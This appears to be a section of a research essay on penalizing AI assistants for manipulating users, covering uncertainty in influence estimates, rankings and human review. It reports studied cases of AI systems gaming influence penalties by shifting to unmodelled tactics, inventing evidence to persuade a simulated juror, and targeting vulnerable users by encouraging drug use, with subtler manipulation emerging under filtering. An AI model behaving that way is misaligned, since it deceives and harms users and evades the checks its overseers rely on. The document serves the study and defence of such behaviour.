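How the effect grows is much less certain than whether it exists. Over a year of daily mentions, the logarithmic rule predicts about twice as large a rise in belief as the rule with a ceiling, so it would also make the penalty about twice as large.

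Effects sometimes carry over well from one system to another. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, beliefs moved by nearly the same amount, about 16 points in either direction. But in the political experiments, the effects of two releases of GPT-4o differed by more than a third, so a designer can't assume that an effect will carry over.

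Adding effects together causes two problems. First, the total depends on the scale used. If two independent pieces of evidence would each raise a user's belief from 0.50 to 0.75, adding the changes in probability gives 1.00, or complete certainty, while adding the changes in log odds gives 0.90. Second, the same effect may be counted twice. An experiment in which an assistant praises a brand for a month measures the total effect on liking, including any part that comes from familiarity or from believing the claims. A designer who then adds separate terms for mere exposure and repetition penalizes the assistant twice for the same change.

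The choice of baseline depends partly on values, so better data can't settle it. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations moved users from around 130 degrees towards 80, so they were not neutral. Random answers would make no sense as a baseline for an assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. Each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

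Errors in these claims multiply. Suppose the immediate effect could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the adjustment for a new setting by a factor of 2 and the allowance for fading by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about 4, and a penalty set at 0.30 could reasonably have been anything from 0.08 to 1.2.

### Influence that the model leaves out

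So far the errors have been the same whatever the assistant does. Training an assistant against the penalty makes them worse, because it favours effects that the user model misses. Suppose the assistant can sell the coffee either by repeatedly mentioning the brand, which the model covers, or by playing on the user's worries about her health, which the model mostly leaves out.

| | Mention the brand | Play on her worries |
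|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True change in attitude | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Change predicted by the model | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reward after the penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Without a penalty, the assistant mentions the brand, and her attitude changes by 0.60 points. With the penalty, it plays on her worries instead, and the change is 0.90 points. The penalty increased the assistant's influence even though the model's figure for mentions was exactly right. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so this can happen without the assistant intending anything.

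The same thing can happen when the model leaves nothing out and is correct on average. Suppose an assistant can choose among 100 replies that would all change the user's attitude by 0.60 points, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lowest prediction will be about 0.10 on average. If the replies are equally useful for the task, the assistant will send the one with that prediction, and the model will have underestimated its effect by about 0.50.

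Carroll and colleagues' results show no sign of this problem. The penalized recommender they trained on the learned model did slightly better with the true users than the model predicted (15.52 against 15.15). But that recommender could choose among only six mixes of items, so it had few errors to exploit. A language model would probably have more, because it can write almost anything.

Experiments with language models suggest the problem is real. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a prosecutor who uses a fixed list of evidence to persuade a simulated juror. The only substantial reward was the change in the juror's belief. Against a sceptical juror, the smaller model's average effect rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The reward included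 no penalty for inventing evidence, though the model had not been told to do so.

The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 forbidden strategies that another model detected. This cut the use of those strategies by more than half, but the persuasive effect grew by only about 27% during training. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as threats. Distortions, such as invented evidence, were harder to remove. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt without penalizing them had little lasting effect, and training the models to recognize invented claims barely changed how often they used forbidden strategies.

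A user model can also miss people who differ from the average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, 2% of the users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a system moves 2% of its users by 40 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest, the average change is 0.8 points, so a penalty based on the average would be very small.

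These experiments used simulated listeners and didn't test a penalty from a hand-built user model, so they can't show how badly such a penalty would fail. A designer can look for the problem directly with a randomized trial that compares the trained assistant with a harmless substitute. If people change much more than the user model predicts, the assistant is probably influencing them in a way the model leaves out.

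### Bounds, rankings and human review

If a designer can't set an exact penalty, one option is to base it on the largest plausible effect. For a single repetition, the top of the prediction interval is 1.25, which gives a penalty of 0.63 at $\lambda$ = 0.5, compared with 0.19 from the average effect. The higher penalty protects users if the effect is large, but it also discourages useful repetition, such as reminding someone that two of her medicines shouldn't be taken together. If that reminder is worth 0.40 to the task, the assistant gives it under the average penalty but not under the higher one.

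The higher figure also bounds only the influence that the model includes. In the health-worries example, raising the penalty for mentions would give the assistant an even stronger reason to play on the worries.

Another option is to use the model only to rank policies. Many errors then cancel out. If every mention has the same positive effect, thirty mentions change a user more than ten do, however large that effect is. A designer with several equally useful versions of an assistant could choose the one with the smallest predicted influence without setting $\lambda$. Ranking doesn't help when a more useful version is also more influential, because the designer then has to know how much influence the extra usefulness justifies. It can also fail if the model is wrong about the shape of the effect, for example when liking falls after many showings. Carroll and colleagues' learned model got the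 order right only where the true differences were large.

The least demanding use of predicted effects is to decide what people should check. Carroll and colleagues suggest flagging a policy for investigation when it moves users far from the baselines. Single conversations could be flagged in the same way, even with a fairly weak predictor. Suppose predicted and actual changes correlate at 0.46, the best result in Shen and colleagues' study, and both are roughly normally distributed. If reviewers read the tenth of conversations with the largest predicted rises in belief, they will find about 30% of the conversations in the top tenth for actual rises. That is three times as many as in a random tenth, although they would still miss most of them.

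Review is much less useful if the designer also trains the assistant to avoid it. Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. It is safer to apply the predictor only after the assistant has been trained. Reviewers should also read a small random sample of the conversations it doesn't flag, to estimate how much it misses.
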